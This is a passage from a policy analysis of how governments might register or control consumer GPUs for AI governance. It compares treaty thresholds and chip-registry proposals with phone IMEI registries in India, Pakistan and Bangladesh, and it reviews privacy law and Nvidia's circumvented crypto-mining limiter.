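MIRI states that the thresholds should leave out most household and personal use. It estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold of 16 H100s corresponds to between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs. The number is a little lower for the best gaming card, the RTX 5090. Forty of these cards have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the same as 16 H100s, and would also roughly match their speed if they ran at the average speed of the GPUs in Pluralis-8B. A forty-first card would exceed the threshold and bring the total cost to about $270,000. Hardly any gamer owns that many cards, but a cryptocurrency miner might.

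The draft treaty's legal text is less clear than its intention. Its definition of "AI chips" includes GPUs, and may include hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" that people can repurpose. The technical body would have to authorise every sale and track all newly produced AI chips until they reached a declared cluster. Read literally, those rules could apply to a single gaming card in a shop.

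In the commentary, however, Scher and colleagues ask governments only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is about three RTX 5090s. They rejected a formal register of all such chips, partly because they expected few to remain unaccounted for once governments had registered the clusters. That expectation is plausible for H100s but less so for gaming cards, because there are millions of them.

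They also suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory, which the RTX 5090 does not have. A future annex would have to settle the definition. Sales to countries outside the treaty would need authorisation in any case, because that rule covers nearly all modern chips.

The appendix has the clearest evidence on how the treaty would treat individual owners. Its table lists when governments would register clusters of each size. The entry for one H100-equivalent is "Never", and that column lists no method for finding one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so".

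Scher and colleagues do suggest one measure that could reach individuals. Manufacturers could bundle location tracking with important security updates to give owners a reason to install it. But owners could refuse the update, and Scher and colleagues would use the method only as a supplement.

Owners who pool their cards would lose this freedom. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips networked "to perform workloads together", wherever they are. At its peak, Pluralis-8B ran as fast as about 40 H100s, two and a half times the threshold. Its organisers would have had to put the machines in a declared facility and train with inspectors present, which would have defeated the purpose of a pooled run. In Covenant-72B, each participant's eight B200s would have crossed the threshold on their own, at about 18 H100-equivalents. The draft would therefore outlaw large pooled runs on gaming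 cards, but investigators would have no list of cards to help them find those runs.

Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research. Governments would have to control or ban work on distributed training that could allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips and training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The size of cluster that governments have to monitor would fall just as fast:

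threshold after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t H100-equivalents

After one year, the threshold would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3, or about 13 RTX 5090s. It would reach a single RTX 5090 in about three years and four months. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 and nobody has restricted the research since, so by their reasoning a threshold of 16 is already too high.

The exemption for gamers therefore depends on a ban on some computer science research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Some people would surely find this ban harder to accept than a register of graphics cards.

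### Other registry designs

Most other plans have a narrower purpose. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips to catch smuggling. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip, and BIS would inspect a random sample. Suppose the registry lists S chips and smugglers have taken N of them. To have a probability p of picking at least one missing chip, BIS would need this many inspections:

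inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips had been smuggled, inspectors would need to check 229 chips at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Two rounds a year would take about 460 inspections. Owners could post each selected chip to the nearest of 30 American trade offices, where staff would check its identity and look for tampering. Fist and Grunewald estimated a total cost of about $11 million a year, and suggested that BIS might exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market.

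Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, studied a similar American registry for high-end AI chips. It found that registering new chips would be fairly simple, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. It found that tracking resales abroad would be harder, because the United States would have to extend its export law to cover deals between foreign companies, and its allies would probably object. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also proposes starting with a registry of the most advanced chips, each with a unique ID, and later building it into an international agreement.

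*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two sets of records as part of a "Pause Button" for AI training. In the first, chip factories would report what they made and sold. The second would record every later owner of each high-performance chip, along with the chip's location and declared use. The paper does not define "high-performance" but suggests using standard speed tests to set a cutoff. If the cutoff were low enough, it could include gaming cards.

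In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) focus on how countries could check each other's use of chips. They cautiously assume that training across many sites will work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that the rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They propose special hardware in data centres to check what the chips compute, and a jointly trusted data centre to process sensitive information. They concentrate on data centres, and think that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons would be very difficult to verify.

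Under another design, an international non-profit would record every AI chip at the factory and stop tracking it once it reached a low-risk owner. A gamer who bought one card would leave only a reference, such as the shop's order number, while someone who bought thousands would stay on the register. If an AI company later bought the gamer's card, it would have to report the purchase. This is the only plan of these that deals directly with cards moving between private and industrial use.

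| Plan | What it covers | Threshold | Who keeps the records | Consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters and the chips in them | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Governments and the technical body, with copies to the US and China | Mostly exempt, unless one owner or a pool exceeds the threshold |
| CNAS | Each exported chip | Chips under US export control | BIS | Only if export controls apply |
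| Convergence Analysis | Each chip and its transfers | High-end AI chips | BIS | Outside the high-end group |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Factory output and each chip | Undecided | An international body | Depends on the threshold |
| Harack and colleagues | Computing in data centres | Small sites as well as large | A jointly trusted data centre would process the data | Not the focus |
| Non-profit register | Each chip until a low-risk sale | Type of chip, number bought and buyer | An international non-profit | Small buyers exempt, bulk buyers included |

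### The argument over exempting consumer hardware

People who want a low threshold worry mainly about distributed training. If it works as well as Harack and colleagues assume, a developer could stay below any threshold by dividing the hardware among enough sites. Rahman's simulations and Ansari's warning both support that concern.

Others would leave small-scale hardware alone, citing the privacy concern that Sastry and colleagues raise, the cost, and the small share of compute that consumer hardware provides. Scher and colleagues likewise expect governments to secure most AI chips quickly by starting with the largest clusters.

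But even a small share can be enough to break the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must find old AI chips as well as track new ones because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. The same reasoning applies to gaming cards. The 330 GPUs that could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in a year are equivalent to only about 130 H100s, too few to notice in any global total.

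Defenders of an exemption can reply that a training run on cards in people's homes would need more like 1,900 cards. A group that size would probably have to recruit openly, which would give investigators an organiser to look for.

The cost argument is strongest against inspections. Fist and Grunewald budgeted about $200 for each one, on top of fixed costs. That is 0.5% of the price of a $40,000 data-centre chip but nearly half the $420 price of an RTX 5050. Large numbers of cards also raise the total cost. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 1,900 cards were missing from a registry of 100 million, officials would have to inspect about 121,000 cards, at a cost of $24 million per round. For the same chance with 330 missing cards, they would need almost 700,000 inspections, costing $140 million.

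Supporters could drop the inspections and rely on sales records, which many shops already keep. The registry would then cost much less, but nobody would know how accurate it was.

Supporters can also address privacy concerns by having the registry store an order number while the shop keeps the buyer's name. That would protect most owners until a government asked the shop for the name. The harm from penalties would be harder to limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that governments could cut off uncooperative chip owners from firmware updates, and even from electricity or the internet. They had companies and large facilities in mind, but cutting off a home's electricity or internet over a graphics card would punish everyone who lives there.

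More fundamentally, a low threshold might not reveal pooled training at all. Inspections find missing chips, but a card in a pooled run stays at home with its registered owner, so its registry entry remains correct throughout. Investigators would have to discover the run some other way before the records could help them identify participants.

No threshold can cover scattered cards lent to a training run without also covering gamers' cards, because one RTX 5090 is about 0.4 H100-equivalents in either use. Lowering the treaty's threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 1 would cover people with three or more of these cards but still miss everyone who joined a training run with one.

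A threshold based on purchases looks more useful. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If shops had to report these sales, a registry could record most people building a cluster or a stockpile while leaving out ordinary gamers. A patient buyer could avoid the rule by buying two cards at a time from different shops, unless the shops shared their records.

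## Phone registries and what a GPU registry would require

A mobile phone identifies itself whenever it joins a network, so phone registries have better information than a GPU registry could get from sales records. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh all run national phone registries, and their experience is the best guide to how a government could track millions of small, privately owned devices.

### How a phone registry works

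Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number, the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). The first eight digits identify the model. The next six are a serial number, so one model code covers a million phones. The last digit is a checksum, which catches typing errors but not fraud, since anyone can calculate it. The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, has had the authority to allocate model codes since 2000, according to its *Industry services*. A manufacturer gets a code from a regional body, TÜV SÜD in most of the world or TAF in mainland China, and then assigns the serial numbers itself.

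Each network operator has a list of IMEIs, and India's Central Equipment Identity Register (CEIR) connects these lists. The Ministry of Communications' *Sanchar Saathi CEIR Dashboard* describes three lists that such a register can hold: a white list of phones that may connect, a black list of phones that may not, and a grey list of phones whose status is undecided. When a phone tries to connect, it sends its IMEI, and the network refuses service if the number is on the black list. A thief can't get round this by changing the SIM card or operator, because all the operators share the list. Indian networks also reject phones whose IMEI is invalid or all zeros.

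The owner of a stolen phone files a police report, gets a replacement SIM card, and submits a form with the report and proof of identity. The networks then block the phone within 24 hours, although the police can still trace it. An owner who gets the phone back tells the police and fills in another form to unblock it. Anyone buying a second-hand phone can first text its IMEI to a government number to check whether it is blacklisted.

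The Indian dashboard shows 5,784,779 phones blocked and 3,599,757 traced. Getting the phones back is harder than tracing them. Press Information Bureau's *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) gives earlier totals of 4.2 million blocked and 2.6 million traced. The police had returned only 723,000 of those traced phones (about 28%) to their owners, even though each one had been detected when it connected to a network.

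India mainly uses its register to block phones that someone has reported, and owners of ordinary phones don't need to register them. Pakistan's stricter Device Identification Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) began on 1 December 2018. According to Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue, DIRBS automatically registers compliant phones and eventually blocks the rest. Travellers and importers have to register the phones they bring in and pay any duty. A GPU registry would have to resemble Pakistan's system more than India's, because its purpose would be to find cards that nobody had reported.

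Pakistan had blocked 50 million phones by November 2019, according to the latest figures in the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Clarification* (2023). The country had 76.8 million mobile broadband subscribers at the time. Only 18 million of the blocked devices were non-standard. The other 32 million had valid GSMA numbers, but the authority objected that people had brought them in through unofficial channels and cost the government revenue.

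This income gives Pakistan a reason to keep paying for the system. A GPU registry would bring in no money unless the government attached a tax or fee to it.

The authority denied that DIRBS had slowed the spread of mobile broadband, and pointed out that subscriptions had risen from 51.8 million in January 2018. That is weak evidence, because almost a year of the growth came before DIRBS began.

### Copied numbers

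An IMEI is only a number that the phone sends, so a counterfeiter can give a phone any IMEI. *Device Homologation Best Practice* (Khalid, 2023), a presentation by a director of Pakistan's telecom regulator, distinguishes cloning, which transfers a genuine phone's IMEI to another device, from duplication, in which two or more phones have the same IMEI. In both cases the register doesn't show which phone is genuine, and blocking the number would also cut off an innocent owner.

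In 2011, India recorded 604 cases in which more than 100 phones shared a single IMEI, according to the Parliament of India (2012), and the government knew of no way to remove such phones from the network. In Pakistan, Daily Times' *PTA blocks over 175,000 illegal IMEI devices* (2021) reported 880,780 cloned or duplicated IMEIs linked to 5.28 million phone numbers, an average of six numbers each.

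Bangladesh found far more duplication when it launched its National Equipment Identity Register (NEIR) on 1 January 2026. Over the previous decade, about 39.1 million phones had used the same IMEI, a string of nines, according to bdnews24.com's *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026). Another 586,331 had used zero. The five most common duplicated IMEIs accounted for nearly 45 million phones.

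The government couldn't disconnect that many people, so it put the phones on a grey list and promised that every phone already in use would keep working. A GPU registry that began with unreliable serial numbers would probably need the same exemption for GPUs already in use.

### Why GPUs have no gatekeeper

Phone registries rely mainly on the mobile network. It reads the IMEI of every phone that connects, so the government can enrol phones without any help from their owners. It can also refuse service to unregistered phones, which makes them much less useful. The government has few operators to supervise, with only four in Bangladesh, for example.

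A GPU runs games and trains models just as fast in a PC with no internet connection. Pooled training does require a connection, but the internet provider only carries data to and from a home router and receives no identifier for the graphics card behind it. An unregistered GPU would therefore work as well as a registered one unless another party could refuse to serve it.

Online games could do this for some owners. Several game companies already ban cheaters by their hardware identifiers, which some cheaters fake with software. But losing access to online games would penalize the wrong people. It would annoy a gamer who forgot to register, but wouldn't matter to someone who had bought 40 cards to train AI models.

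The driver is a better candidate, because games and AI training both need one. Nvidia could require a card's owner to register before downloading the driver. But an installed driver works offline, and owners could share copies. AMD and Intel publish the source code of their Linux drivers, so a programmer could remove the check. A more robust check would have to be in the card's firmware, which is where Nvidia put its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

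### How many cards a registry would cover

Quarterly figures from Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, add up to about 47 million graphics cards for PCs shipped in the year through the third quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* cites 11.8 million, although Jon Peddie Research's percentage changes imply about 11.4 million. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, gives 11.2 million for the third.

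The installed base (the cards already sold and still in use) is several times larger. The firm forecasts 172 million cards for 2028, 183 million for 2029 and 193 million for 2030. These figures come from three different quarterly reports and are probably rough. Between the last two reports, the firm changed its shipment forecast from a fall of 2.5% a year up to 2030 to a fall of 9.1% a year up to 2028. The arithmetic below uses the round number of 200 million.

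These figures exclude the GPUs built into gaming laptops. They also exclude integrated graphics, the small GPU inside the main processor of most ordinary PCs. Manufacturers shipped 75.5 million PC GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*). Shipments fell by 3.6% in the third quarter (Peddie, 2026, *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*), which implies about 72.8 million. *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter* (Peddie) forecasts an installed base of 2.87 billion by 2029. A law that said "GPU" without defining it would therefore cover about 15 times as many devices as one limited to graphics cards, and most of the extra devices would be office laptops of no use for training large models.

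Another source of data is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam. It shows how common each GPU is among users who agree to take part. A government could use it to see roughly which cards people own, but it does not list the owners.

### Identity and enrolment

A GPU registry would need an identifier that is harder for owners to copy than an IMEI. Nvidia's software displays a unique identifier for each GeForce card, but someone who controls the operating system can change the displayed value. The usual solution is a secret key inside the chip, like the one the H100 uses for attestation. The manufacturer would send the registry the matching public key. The registry could then send a card a random number to sign, and use the public key to check the signature.

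Someone who recorded the reply couldn't use it again, because the next check would have a different random number. To clone the card, a counterfeiter would have to extract the secret key from the chip. A separate security chip that can hold such a key costs less than a dollar, but a workshop could unsolder it and attach it to another card, so the key would have to be part of the GPU itself.

Enrolling new cards would be the easiest part of the scheme. Three companies (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) design nearly all the GPUs on these cards, and 47 million new cards a year is only about one and a half per second. Each entry would need the card's public key, model and amount of memory. The retailer could then record the sale.

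Cards already in people's homes would be much harder to register. Pakistan could enrol existing phones automatically because they were already connecting to networks. A government would have to ask GPU owners to register, and it doesn't know who they are. Shops have records of some sales, but not of what happened to the cards afterwards. Manufacturers could enrol cards through a driver update, but only if the owners installed it. Even then, cards without a protected key could report only a number that the owner could change.

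Even if owners registered 99% of 200 million cards, 2 million would remain unregistered. That is over 1,000 times the roughly 1,900 cards that a large pooled training run might need.

The government could instead register only new cards and wait for the old ones to wear out. With 193 million cards in use and 47 million sold each year, a card lasts about 4.1 years on average. If the total stays constant and old cards are no more likely to go out of use than new ones, the share of cards in the registry after t years is:

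share registered = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 4.1)

That gives 62% after four years and 86% after eight, when 27 million cards would still be unregistered. The best cards would probably take longer to disappear, because people keep expensive hardware or resell it. These are also the cards that matter most for AI, such as the RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s in Pluralis-8B.

A registry limited to high-end cards would be smaller and not affect most gamers. Starting with a broad list would also be worthwhile, since officials can delete a model that turns out not to matter far more easily than they can trace cards they never recorded.

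### Resale, repair and scrapping

When an owner sells a card, the buyer would have to confirm the transfer. Otherwise a seller could hide a card by claiming to have sold it to someone who never received it. The registry would also have to check the buyer's identity, at least once, or people could register cards under invented names. This would be a lot of paperwork for a private sale between two gamers.

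Nobody knows how many cards change hands each year. If one in ten did, the registry would have to process 20 million transfers a year. If people failed to report 5% of them, it would gain a million wrong entries a year. Gifts, inheritances and PCs sold with the card still inside would add more.

A deposit could encourage owners to keep their entries up to date. For example, the manufacturer could pay 5% of a card's price to the registry, which would return the money to the registered owner in five yearly payments. The deposit on a $6,599 RTX 5090 would be $330, or $66 a year, which many people would bother to claim. On a $420 RTX 5050 it would be $21, and most people wouldn't bother to claim $4.20 a year. The system would work best for expensive cards, although it would raise their initial price.

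If the key is in the GPU, a repair shop could replace a fan or a power connector without changing the card's identity. If it replaced the GPU, it would have to register a new device and account for the old one. India's government advises phone owners to use authorised service centres because other repairers might tamper with the IMEI. A similar rule for graphics cards would harm independent repair shops, and people would resent it.

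A card's key would also stay the same when a workshop added memory to it, so someone would have to report the upgrade to the registry.

Scrapping is the weakest point. If 47 million cards are sold each year and the installed base grows by about 10 million, roughly 37 million go out of use, or 100,000 a day. Officials might manage to certify the destruction of H100s, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, but they could hardly do the same for 100,000 graphics cards a day. They would have to trust owners or accept certificates from recycling companies, so anyone who wanted to hide a card could easily claim it had broken. The registry could stop accepting reports signed with that card's key, but the card would still work offline.

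### Access and appeals

India's text-message service is a good model for public access. It gives a buyer the phone's manufacturer, model and status, but not the owner's name. A GPU registry could do the same and warn buyers about stolen cards. Police with a court order could ask for the owner's identity.

Some supporters of chip registries want the full list to be public, so that outsiders can check it and researchers can study it. That might suit data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, but it would also let burglars look up which homes had a card worth $6,599. Access for foreign governments is a harder problem, because a registry under an international treaty would have to let each country check the others' figures. Countries could exchange totals and let inspectors examine a sample of entries without handing over every name.

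The first day of Bangladesh's phone registry shows why a GPU registry would need to give owners a quick way to appeal. *NEIR rollout triggers network issues, NID mismatches* (Hasan, 2026) describes a man whose phone stopped working after a text message had confirmed its registration. Mobile operators said thousands of customers had similar problems. Another man found 212 handsets under his national identity number, although he used only two.

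The regulator and the operators disagreed about the cause. The regulator blamed a separate limit on SIM cards and the large number of phones with the same IMEI, which had led the system to block new connections. The operator Banglalink suspected that the government's platform lacked capacity, and said it had recommended a gradual launch. The 212 handsets appeared because operators had uploaded more than three billion records, including old ones, and the system displayed them all with the current date.

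These people could at least put their SIM card in another phone. The owner of a blocked graphics card might need it for work and have no substitute. If a GPU registry wrongly flagged only one card in 10,000, it would affect 20,000 owners. A grey list would help here too, because the card could keep working until a person had reviewed the case, with a deadline for the decision. But someone who was really hiding cards would get the same extra time.

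### The load of a real-time registry

The load on a real-time registry depends on the number of cards and the time between their reports:

messages per second = number of GPUs ÷ seconds between reports

For 200 million GPUs that are always on, the load would be:

| Time between reports | Messages per second | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333,000 | 28.8 billion |
| 1 hour | 55,600 | 4.8 billion |
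| 1 day | 2,300 | 200 million |
| 1 week | 330 | 29 million |

If GPUs reported every ten minutes, the registry would receive three billion records every two and a half hours, as many as Bangladesh's operators uploaded. Large internet services handle more than that. WhatsApp, for example, was carrying about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. If each report were a kilobyte, the registry would receive about 29 terabytes a day, which is not much for a modern data centre. Checking the signatures would also be manageable, requiring 333 processor cores at a modest 1,000 signatures per second per core.

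The real load would be lower, because most home computers are off for much of the day. That also makes the reports much harder to interpret. A card that stops reporting may be hidden in a warehouse, or its owner may be on holiday, and the registry would receive no data to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose that the registry learns each owner's habits and ignores ordinary nights and weekends, and that only 0.1% of cards fall silent each day for other innocent reasons:

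false alarms per day = 200,000,000 × 0.001 = 200,000

The 100,000 cards that go out of use each day would account for half of that rate if nobody reported them. An innocent owner would have about a 31% chance of triggering at least one alarm over a year.

Suppose a smuggler takes 10,000 cards over a year and disconnects them. That adds 27 real cases a day, or about one for every 7,300 false alarms. If an investigator could settle 20 cases a day, the registry would need 10,000 investigators working every day. An automatic message to the owner might resolve 95% of the alarms and cut the number of investigators to 500, but the smuggler could also reply that the card had broken.

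Investigators would do better to look for patterns, such as 40 cards with the same owner that stop reporting in the same week. A careful smuggler would spread the purchases over many names to avoid this. None of this would reveal a pooled training run, because no card goes missing.

Fast reporting adds little because building a stockpile takes months. Weekly reports would reveal the missing cards nearly as well as reports every ten minutes, with a thousandth of the traffic. Waiting a month before raising an alarm would prevent most false alarms from holidays and broken routers, but scrapped cards would still trigger them.

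### Would the public accept it?

In January 1999, Intel announced that its new processor, the Pentium III, would have a unique serial number that software could read. Intel expected online shops to use the number to confirm customers' identities, and companies to use it to keep track of their PCs. Within days, privacy groups called for a boycott because they feared websites would use the number to track people across the internet. Intel offered software to turn the number off, but the German computer magazine *c't* soon reported that a program could turn it back on without the user noticing. In April 2000, Intel said it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors.

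Intel's serial number for the Pentium III was much less intrusive than a GPU registry would be, because no law required anyone to report it and no government had a list of owners. But people have since become used to hardware with unique identifiers. Every phone has an IMEI, and Windows 11 officially requires a security module that contains a unique key. When Microsoft announced that requirement, the main complaint was that older PCs didn't meet it. So the Pentium III case is probably a poor guide to how people would react to a key in a GPU today, though it is a better guide to how they would react if they thought someone was using the key to watch them.

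More recently, on 28 November 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications ordered phone manufacturers to preload Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones. The order gave them 90 days, required them to add the app to unsold phones through software updates, and prohibited disabling its functions. Opposition politicians and digital rights groups called it a surveillance tool, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse.

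The Press Information Bureau defended the app on 2 December. It called the app "fully voluntary" in the same document that mentioned the order, and said users could delete it at any time. It also promised that the app collected as little personal information as possible and shared it only with law enforcement, and only when the law required it. The government withdrew the order the next day, saying enough people were installing the app by choice.

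India kept the phone register, and the number of blocked phones is still growing. People had more reason to accept the register than the compulsory app, because it blocks a stolen phone at the owner's request and sometimes helps recover it. People objected mainly to the government putting software on everyone's phone, and more than 14 million had downloaded the app voluntarily.

A GPU registry could offer owners a similar benefit. Graphics cards are now expensive enough to steal, and a way to check for stolen cards would help buyers and insurers. But without a gatekeeper the registry couldn't stop a stolen card from working, so the benefit would be smaller than for phones. If registration were voluntary, many honest owners might sign up, but the registry would miss anyone with something to hide.

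Traders might oppose a GPU registry more strongly than gamers. In Bangladesh, phone traders surrounded the regulator's office and blocked roads in December 2025, and the government postponed the launch of its phone registry by about two weeks. On the day the registry went live, a group of traders attacked the office, and a court sent 45 of them to jail, bdnews24.com reported. Many traders had stocks of phones on which nobody had paid import duty. The Financial Express' *BD to launch NEIR on Jan 1* (2025) reported that importers and traders had a final three months to make their phones legal. A GPU registry could meet similar resistance from dealers in second-hand cards and from workshops that modify them.

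### Data protection

A card's serial number reveals little by itself, but it becomes personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) once a registry links it to a name or address. Bangladesh's NEIR makes that kind of link for phones, connecting each IMEI to the user's identity card and SIM registration.

The GDPR would affect the design of a GPU registry in several ways:

- The registry would need a basis in law. Consent wouldn't do, because owners could not freely refuse.
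- Officials could collect only the data they needed. A country or city might be enough to detect smuggling, in which case they would have no good reason to store a home address.
- They would have to delete old entries. Bangladesh's man with 212 handsets shows what can happen when a system keeps everything.
- Owners would have the right to see their entries and correct mistakes.
- Because the registry would cover so many people, its operator would have to assess the privacy risks before starting. After a leak, it would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.
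- Sending the data outside the EU would require safeguards abroad. A treaty that gave copies to the United States and China would have great difficulty meeting this condition.

Using the data for other purposes would also be a problem. Phone registries already combine crime prevention with tax collection, and a list of expensive graphics cards would interest tax officials, customs officers and perhaps the police in cases unrelated to AI. The GDPR restricts such reuse, but a later law could permit it.

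Reports every ten minutes would be the hardest part to justify. They would show when each owner's computer was on, and so when many people woke up, went to bed or left for a holiday. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that required telecom companies to store records of nearly everyone's calls and internet use, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. The same would be true of almost every owner in a GPU registry. A government could argue that AI is a threat to national security. The court has since allowed broader data collection to counter such threats, but only for limited periods and while the threat is serious.

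The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR. Its Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce new systems of records about individuals, which is a much lower barrier. Political opposition might be a bigger obstacle. Since 1986, federal law has barred the government from using its rules on gun dealers to create a national registry of firearms or their owners, and gamers could reasonably object to having their graphics cards tracked more closely than guns.

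## Nvidia's mining limiter and how firmware mandates could work

Mobile networks can block unregistered phones, but graphics cards work without a network, so a government would have to build enforcement of any rule on gaming cards into the cards themselves. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when it used drivers and firmware to halve the speed at which some of its cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. About 14 months later, a mining company had fully removed the limit from most of the affected cards.

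### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Ethereum miners earned money by running a calculation called a hash over and over in search of a winning result. Gaming cards did this well, and by early 2021 miners were buying so many that gamers had trouble finding any. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards that could not display graphics.

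The RTX 3060's driver looked for patterns typical of Ethereum mining and slowed the card when it found them. A limit in the driver alone would be easy to remove, because owners can install a modified driver. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's firmware) would prevent this, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. Nvidia did not publish the details, but a handshake of this kind usually works like this:

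1. When the card starts, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and refuses to run an altered version.
2. The firmware checks that Nvidia also signed the parts of the driver that control the chip.
3. The driver finds out from the chip and firmware whether the card is a limited model, and applies the limit if it is.

Someone who changed only the driver or only the firmware would therefore fail a check elsewhere. PC Invasion added that Nvidia encrypts the BIOS on its modern cards, which makes it hard to rewrite. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was more sceptical and compared the limiter to copy protection, which has a poor record. Miners needed to break only one driver, which would then work on every RTX 3060. The security company Sophos likened the limiter to a denial-of-service attack on software that Nvidia's own customers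 had chosen to run.

Nvidia was the first to break the limiter, by accident. The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and by 15 March miners had found that one of Nvidia's test drivers removed the limit (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*). Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (Laptop Mag, *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). The handshake did not block the driver because it came from Nvidia. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall copies already downloaded. A later driver restored the limit, and RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would not work with older drivers.

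In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made cards across most of its range, under the name Lite Hash Rate. By August, mining software could get about 70% of full speed from them. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The hardware site TechPowerUp reported that NiceHash then reached 90% of full speed on the last version of the limiter.

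Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the next month without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). For *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti with the old and new drivers. The card's speed at mining a currency similar to Ethereum rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second.

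The limiter slowed mining for more than a year, even though miners could make money by removing it. That was probably worthwhile for a company trying to get through a shortage. A government would need a firmware limit to last much longer, because a graphics card stays in use for about four years on average and a single workaround can spread to every owner.

But Nvidia had also chosen a difficult task, because the driver had to recognise one kind of calculation among everything a GPU might run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, judged that a licensing system would probably be simpler to build because it would not have to tell workloads apart.

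### What consumer GPUs can prove today

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sign the firmware for their graphics cards, and the chips check it when they start. The chips also have protected circuits for copy-protected video that prevent the PC's owner from accessing the decrypted video. Gaming cards therefore already contain some hardware that restricts what their owners can do. But none of the three companies appears to offer attestation for these cards, which would let an outsider verify which chip a card has and which firmware it is running.

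The companies have focused on servers. Nvidia provides attestation for the H100 and its successors. AMD's best-known system protects virtual machines on its server processors and, as Ansari notes, mainly attests to the processor, not a GPU. In 2021, Intel began dropping a protected area called SGX from its consumer processors. Researchers had repeatedly broken SGX by then, and Ansari takes its history as a warning about how hard such protection is to build.

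Windows 11 requires a security module called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that some multiplayer games use it to catch cheats. A TPM can sign a report on how the PC started, including any start-up code the PC loaded from the graphics card. But the TPM is separate from the graphics card. It cannot identify the GPU chip or report what the GPU does after start-up, and an owner can move the card to another PC.

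Even the H100 would not be secure enough for a mandate. It has no sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the computer can reset or forge the chip's counters, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have also broken the chip's protected mode at low cost.

CNAS is more optimistic about the technology because Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features. Ansari's estimate that development would take 18 months to four years comes from CNAS, which was considering data-centre chips. CNAS thought limited measures on consumer GPUs might be useful if the United States placed export controls on them, but it would have preferred manufacturers to make consumer and data-centre chips more different from each other.

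### What a mandate could require

A firmware mandate could ask for four things, most of which appear in a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. They need different hardware:

| Requirement | Hardware needed | On gaming cards now |
|---|---|---|
| Report the card's identity | A secret key that the owner cannot read, and signed firmware | Signed firmware, but no attestation that outsiders can use |
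| Report how the card is used | Counters, and a protected way to send their readings | Counters, but the owner can falsify the readings |
| Limit links to other GPUs | Keys by which chips recognise each other, and control over every connection | No such control |
| Run only with a licence | Signed firmware, a block on older firmware, and protected memory | Signed firmware; makers publish little about the rest |

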